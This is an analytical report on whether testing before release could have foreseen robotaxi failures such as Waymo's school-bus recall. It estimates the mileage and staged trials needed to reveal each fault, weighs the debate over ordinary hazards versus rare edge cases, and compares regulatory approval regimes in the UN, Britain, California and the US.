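Recalls also leave out the faults that companies catch in testing, which changes the proportion of each type of fault as well as the total. In a hypothetical example, a company's software starts with 100 perception gaps and 100 policy errors, and its tests find 90% of the gaps but only 50% of the errors. Ten perception gaps and 50 policy errors then reach public roads. Someone reading the recalls could conclude that the software is five times as prone to policy errors, although the difference comes entirely from the tests.

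## Judging whether testing before release could have predicted the failure

Every fault in the recall table got past the tests its company ran before release. Whether better tests would have caught it depends on the kind of test, the pass mark and the number of trials. The public files seldom give any of these, but an outsider can still work out which tests were possible and roughly how many trials they would have needed.

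### How companies test a release

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists three basic types of testing: simulation, closed courses and public roads. The industry as a whole has no standard way of combining them. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed one specialist at each of nine companies in six countries, and found that they chose tests to suit the function and the evidence they needed. (Most worked for large carmakers and seven came through the researchers' own contacts, so robotaxi operators may work differently.)

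On a closed course, engineers test the real car against props such as dummy pedestrians, which can reveal faults in its sensors and brakes. But each arrangement takes time to set up, so a course can cover only a small number of them. Engineers could easily stage a chain across a driveway or a pickup towed backwards at an angle, but they would have to think of the pickup first.

Scripted scenarios are much easier to vary in simulation. An engineer can describe another car cutting in by its distance and relative speed, then run thousands of combinations. Specialists interviewed by Song and colleagues warned that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because materials, reflections and lighting are hard to reproduce. Simulation is therefore good for finding prediction and policy errors, such as the school-bus fault, but poor for testing whether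 the software detects a chain. Nascimento and colleagues fed false perception results to a simulated car, which shows what a missed object would lead to, but not how often the real system would miss one.

Replay uses recorded sensor data, so the glare and rain are real, but the recorded road users can't react to what the new software does. If the software brakes earlier than the car originally did, the driver behind still moves as recorded, and from then on the recording no longer matches what the car would have sensed.

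Supervised road driving is the only one of these methods that can expose the car to a hazard nobody listed beforehand. It is slow, and when the safety driver takes over, the test may not show how the car would have responded.

Regression tests repeat earlier tests on each new release to check that nothing has stopped working, so they protect only the abilities that already have a test. They also have to test the software in the form the car will run, because one specialist told Song and colleagues that a model can behave differently after engineers convert it for the car's smaller computer.

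### What Waymo's release criteria would catch

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, is the fullest public account of how a robotaxi company makes release decisions. It lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a release but gives no thresholds, so nobody outside the company can check how demanding the criteria are. Four of the criteria relate directly to the failures in the public files.

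*Collision avoidance* covers conflicts that other road users start. Waymo compares its software with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the software must do at least as well as NIEON across groups of scenarios, because beating it in every variation isn't practical. The software could therefore pass a group despite a blind spot in a few of its scenarios. The comparison also starts once a conflict has begun, so it can't settle the dispute about the car's earlier speed in Santa Monica.

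*Rules of the road* is the criterion that should have caught the school-bus fault. It sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios and, for the rules Waymo treats as priorities, target rates such as successes per encounter. Waymo hasn't published whether stopping for school buses was one of those priorities. Even if it was, the software could still have passed, depending on the target. A fault that appears in one encounter out of 1,500 leaves a success rate of 99.93%, which would meet a target of 99.9%.

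*Impeded progress* reasonably penalises improper stops and delays to other vehicles, since stalled robotaxis have blocked streets. But it conflicts with the previous criterion whenever the car should stay stopped, as behind a school bus or in front of a flood. No public evidence shows that pressure to avoid delays caused the school-bus fault, though the fault did involve a feature meant to keep cars out of other vehicles' way.

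*Predicted collision risk* compares expected collisions with a human benchmark. The illegal passes of school buses would barely have affected it.

Approval also determines how fast a release spreads. Waymo can install it on part of the fleet first, cap the mileage and watch for surprises. The software with the school-bus fault was dated 20 August 2025 and reached most cars in mid-September, but Waymo dates its first known case to 22 September. Assuming a tenth of the fleet had the release for the first four weeks, those cars drove about 800,000 miles. At the citation rate worked out below, the chance of at least one citation over that distance was about 41%, so the lack of citations in those weeks was weak evidence that the release was safe.

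### Counting by miles

Suppose failures happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in m miles is exp(−rm), so the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − exp(−rm)

For this to reach 95%, rm must equal ln 20, or about 3. A tester therefore needs about 3/r miles.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus fault, and the software containing it was in wide use for about nine weeks. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary that opened the investigation. That is one citation per 1.5 million miles over about 18 million miles, so a tester would need to drive about 4.5 million similar miles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event. All the companies testing in California together drove only about twice that distance in the year to November 2025. Strictly, the tester would also have to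 restart the count with every software release.

The calculation treats all miles as alike, but they weren't. The release came out in the second half of August, so any road tests before then fell largely in the school holidays, when cars meet few stopped school buses. The calculation also assumes that every car had the faulty software for the whole nine weeks, although Waymo began replacing it on 5 November.

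Citations also undercount violations. The cameras on Austin ISD's buses recorded about 1.5 violations a week. If Waymo's 200 or so cars there each drove 1,000 miles a week, the fleet average, that is one violation per 130,000 miles, 11 times the national citation rate. At that rate, about 400,000 miles of testing would be enough. Some of the Austin violations may have had other causes, so the mileage needed for this fault alone lies somewhere between 400,000 and the estimate based on citations.

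The distances are far longer for deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, and concluded that test driving alone could not do this before release. At 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula 3/r gives 240 million miles, the same order of magnitude as the lower figure. Waymo's cars have now driven further than that without a driver, but they did so in service rather than in testing before release.

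A December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that this way of reasoning is unrealistic because nobody begins testing with no knowledge of the car. It is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to earlier confidence. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a release contains a fault as frequent as the school-bus one. After 1.5 million miles without an event, that chance falls to about 4%. If they had started at 50%, it would still be 27%. Mileage helps most when other tests have already given good reason for confidence.

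### Counting by encounters

Most of those 4.5 million miles included no school bus, but a tester who suspects a problem with buses can stage the stops. If the fault appears in a share p of stops, the chance of seeing it at least once in n stops is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2%, an assumed figure, about 150 stops give a 95% chance of seeing the fault. At five minutes each, those stops would take less than two days' work on a closed course.

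The 2% may be too high. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that the company's cars handled "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000 a week, the 12 citations come to one in 1,500 encounters.

| Basis for the estimate | Assumed failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing one |
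|---|---|---|
| Citations linked to the fault | 1 per 1.5 million miles | 4.5 million miles |
| Violations recorded in Austin | 1 per 130,000 miles | 400,000 miles |
| Citations per bus encounter | 1 in 1,500 encounters | 4,500 encounters |
| Assumed rate in staged stops | 1 in 50 stops | 150 stops |

The two encounter rates differ less than they appear to, because Waymo's "encounters" may include buses that are simply driving along, while every staged stop has the lights flashing and the stop arm out. If as many events per encounter went uncited as the Austin comparison suggests, the rate would be closer to one in 140, and about 400 staged stops would be enough.

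Even 4,500 trials would have been practical, because most could have been replays of recorded encounters instead of track tests. Waymo's cars had been meeting school buses before the summer, and these encounters are among the easier ones to replay because a stopped bus stays where it is whatever the robotaxi does. In 10,000 replays (an assumed number), a fault that appears once in 1,500 encounters would show up about seven times on average, and the chance of missing it altogether would be roughly one in 800. This assumes that Waymo had kept the recordings and that someone had set the scoring software to flag a car that moved before the stop arm folded back.

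The contrast between millions of miles and hundreds of stops therefore shows how much it helps testers to know what to look for. It doesn't show that staged tests can replace road driving, because testers can stage an encounter with a bus only if they have already thought to test for one.

### When trials aren't independent

Both formulas assume independent trials, but cars with the same software can fail together, as seven did in the Bay Area in May 2026.

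Suppose a tester stages 150 stops, 15 at each of ten layouts, and the layout alone decides whether the fault appears. If 2% of possible layouts trigger it, the 150 runs amount to ten trials, and the chance of finding the fault is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Running 150 different layouts once each would raise that chance to about 95%.

Clustering also increases the mileage needed to observe a failure. If failures averaged r per mile but always came in groups of seven, a tester who drove 3/r miles would expect three failures but only 3/7 of a group. The tester would have an exp(−3/7) chance, about 65%, of seeing none, and would need to drive 21/r miles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

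Failures that share a cause also do more damage once the cars are in service. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, cites Koopman's point that a fleet of 1,000 cars is in trouble even if 98% of them handle a dead traffic light correctly. The other 20 may all stall at once when the power fails. Testing cars one at a time can't reveal that, however many tests a company runs.

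A total count of simulated miles is even less informative. Waymo (2024) reported tens of billions of them. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that such a number has "no technical value" unless the company explains how simulated miles correspond to real ones. That seems right, since a billion simulated miles without a school bus would leave this fault undetected.

### Four questions for each case

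To judge whether testing could have predicted a failure, an investigator can ask four questions.

1. Was the hazard known before release?
2. Could somebody have written a test for it?
3. Would the pass mark have caught the fault?
4. Were there enough trials?

Companies rarely publish their real pass marks or trial numbers, so the last two questions usually have no factual answer. In the school-bus case, NHTSA sent Waymo a letter in December 2025 requesting every related test and simulation, along with the criteria Waymo used to judge them. The table below addresses the easier question of whether a sensible pass mark and a number of trials the company could afford would have been enough. "Yes" in the last column means that a competent test programme should have found the fault, not that the company had already seen it.

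| Case | Hazard known? | Test possible? | Pass mark? | Trials? | Foreseeable? (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe pedestrian | Yes; people cross away from crosswalks | Yes; a dummy pushing a bicycle | Yes; brake in time | Yes; probably few, as her label changed repeatedly | Yes (high) |
| Waymo, chains and gates | Yes; car parks have them | Yes; closed course | Yes; no contact | Probably; dozens of chains and backgrounds | Yes (high) |
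| Tesla FSD, glare and fog | Yes; ordinary weather | Yes; replay of such drives | Only if it counts late warnings | Yes; many cars meet these conditions | Yes (high) |
| Cruise, articulated bus | Yes; met daily | Yes, if the bus slows once its front is hidden | Yes; no contact | Perhaps; simulation can vary the timing | Partly (medium) |
| Cruise, hitting the thrown pedestrian | Not this sequence | A simpler one: a person stranded in the next lane | Only if the car must slow for her | Unclear | Doubtful (medium) |
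| Cruise, dragging her | Yes; any car may hit someone | Yes; a dummy low against the bumper | Yes; stay put | Yes; a few dozen positions | Yes (medium) |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Towing yes, this angle no | Only if somebody thought of it | Yes; no contact | Yes; both cars hit it | Doubtful (medium) |
| Waymo, hidden officer | Yes; traffic blocks views | Yes; hide the officer after the signal | Yes; stay stopped | Yes; varied obstructions | Yes (medium) |
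| Waymo, flooded road | Yes; storms are common | Yes, though water is hard to simulate | Only if slowing down isn't enough to pass | Probably; recorded floods would help | Yes (medium) |
| Waymo, utility pole | Yes; poles line alleys | Yes; check damage scores for solid objects | Yes; no low scores | Yes; needs no driving | Yes (medium) |
| Waymo, Santa Monica child | Yes; it was a school run | Yes; a child behind a queue | Only if it covers speed beforehand | Yes; easy to vary | Hazard yes, fault disputed (low) |
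| Waymo, dark traffic lights | Yes; smaller outages came first | Yes; simulate a surge of requests | Yes; a limit on waiting | Yes; a few load tests | Yes (high) |
| Waymo, school-bus recall | Yes; the law covers it | Yes; stage or replay stops | Yes; wait for the arm to fold | Yes; hundreds or thousands | Yes (high) |
| Waymo, wrong remote answer | Yes; people make mistakes | Yes; give agents scenes with known answers | Yes; a limit on wrong "No" answers | Probably; hundreds of questions | Yes (medium) |
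| Waymo, freeway work zones | Yes; roadworks are routine | Yes; varied rows of cones | Yes; stay out | Probably; needs many layouts | Yes (high) |
| Waymo, police traffic break | Yes; an established police method | Yes; closed course | Yes; stay behind | Yes; few variations | Yes (medium) |

Twelve of the 16 failures are rated "yes", meaning that testing before release could have predicted them. In four cases, the prediction depends on the pass mark, because a tester could have staged the right hazard and still approved the software. For example, a car that slows for a flood passes a test of whether it reacts to water, and it fails only if the tester has decided beforehand that it must stop.

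Some of the confidence ratings depend on warnings that came before the event, because these are the best protection against hindsight bias. Waymo's cars had entered coned-off lanes in spring 2026, so we can say without hindsight that Waymo should have tested for them by that October. The school-bus case may also have had an early warning. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine illegal passes from May 2025 to January 2026. Any pass in May would have come months before the faulty release, but the article doesn't give the dates or show when Waymo learned of the passes.

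### Ordinary hazards or endless combinations

The table suggests that most of these were ordinary driving hazards that belonged in any test set. Drivers encounter school buses, roadworks, floods and gates in lessons or on the way to work. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. It concludes that testers should examine basic competence as well as extreme cases.

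That figure is weaker support than it looks, because nearly all driving is in ordinary conditions. If 1% of miles were unusual and ten times as dangerous as the rest, ordinary conditions would still account for 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10), or about 91%, of crashes. The cases in the public files are better evidence because they show the same software repeatedly failing on the same simple hazards.

The opposing view is that rare situations vary endlessly, and each looks obvious only after it has happened. May Mobility's chief executive, Ed Olson, gives the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026). A company could test for disco balls, but it would then have to test for everything else that people carry.

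Koopman (2018) describes two hypothetical cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and are each tested for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| What a billion test miles reveal | Each kind about ten times | About 1% of the kinds |
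| Miles between surprises after fixing what was seen | Far more, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |

The two cars start with the same failure rate, so no one could tell from that rate alone that testing and fixing would nearly perfect one and barely improve the other. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that the simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work if the real distribution is of this second kind.

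Robotaxi failures seem to fall into a few kinds, because the same hazards keep coming back. But recalls mostly cover faults that repeat. A fault that appears once in 100 billion miles would produce one odd crash report, with no pattern to prompt a recall. We therefore can't tell from these records how much of the remaining risk comes from one-off events.

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* goes further, arguing that many edge cases combine familiar things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a road worker holding a portable one, but the car should eventually drive on in the first case and wait for the worker in the second. Testing 1,000 ordinary hazards 150 times each needs 150,000 trials per release, which simulation could handle. Those hazards form 499,500 pairs, and testing each pair 150 times would need about 75 million trials.

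Koopman's definition of "edge case" also makes the term easy to misuse. He counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road, so a school bus could be an edge case for a robotaxi and an ordinary hazard for everyone else. The label explains the failure but doesn't excuse it, and Koopman objects to companies that use it as an excuse. He also recommends special testing around school buses early in a system's design, so his views support both sides of this debate.

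Scenario testing has become the main response to Kalra and Paddock's mileage problem, according to *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026). To observe rare events sooner, Liu and colleagues make dangerous behaviour by other drivers more common in simulation, then weight the results to correct for the change. If a dangerous cut-in happens in one natural encounter out of 10,000 and the simulator produces it in one out of ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Averaging the weighted results gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate from far fewer runs, provided the simulated traffic is realistic.

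This method can miss learned blind spots because the simulator uses a model of human driving, in place of the robotaxi, to identify dangerous moments. It therefore concentrates on situations that are hard for people, but a blind spot may be a situation that people find easy. The study also counts crashes, so a car that passed a school bus without hitting anyone would do well.

Liu and colleagues' other test stages known situations and relies on the assumption that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones. This saves many trials, but trained software may behave very differently in similar cases. The assumption can fail even when the software follows a written rule. In one simulated crash described earlier, slightly increasing the other car's speed prevented the collision.

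The disagreement depends on how specific a test has to be. A plain staged version of the hazard would probably have exposed the faults with school buses, work zones and chains, so the argument that hazards combine in endless ways is a poor defence of them. That argument is much stronger for the towed pickup and the thrown pedestrian, which needed particular combinations. Hindsight can blur this distinction, because a hazard can sound obvious or obscure depending on how it is worded. Any list of hazards should include "a vehicle under tow", but not "a pickup towed backwards with its rear axle steered to one side". A fair check would be to have engineers who haven't read the files list the hazards of a city, then count how many of these cases a plain test of each item would have caught.

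Developers may also find a fault in testing and be unable to remove it. Koopman suspects that retraining is less reliable for end-to-end systems. Waymo wrote that it installed its school-bus hotfix after "successful validation", yet Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the update. Either the validation left out the situations behind many of those incidents, or its pass mark allowed them.

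### What regulators require before release

Under the UN's vehicle rules, a system needs type approval from an authority before its maker can sell it in countries that apply them. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. A broader regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, relies on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), audits of the company, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring in service. A demanding authority would probably have caught the plain failures, such as driving into coned-off lanes, but would probably have missed the towed pickup. Approval is a weaker check on updates, because under a separate UN regulation the maker is the first to assess whether a change affects the approval. The school-bus fault came from an update that its makers presumably hadn't expected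 to change how the cars drove around buses.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be able to drive itself safely and legally before the government authorises it. The act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is close to the standard Koopman applies to Santa Monica. The legal requirement would matter for these cases because breaking a traffic law counts against a car even when nobody is hurt. The government has planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. Whether the scheme would catch such failures depends on the tests behind each authorisation.

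California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying the public, and its 2026 rules also require a safety case. The DMV's April 2025 proposal set a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. At one citation per 1.5 million miles, testing over that distance would have about a 3% chance of revealing the school-bus fault, or about 32% at Austin's rate. A good safety case would reveal more if the reviewers asked for results at school buses and work zones. But the permit mainly governs where and when the cars may drive. Waymo's filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission shows that the DMV approved an amended operating scope on 21 November 2025, five weeks after NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation. California's permits also did not apply in Austin or Atlanta.

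The US government doesn't approve vehicles before release. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal standard tests how well an automated system drives. NHTSA acts on defects afterwards, so federal rules would have caught none of these cases before release. Koopman proposes a basic federal road test covering school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and rail crossings. He accepts that passing wouldn't prove a car safe, but the test would keep clearly incapable cars off the road.

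Such a test would have had a good chance of catching the school-bus fault if Waymo had been required to repeat it on the August 2025 release, with enough different layouts. A single test when the service began would have covered only older software that didn't yet have the fault.
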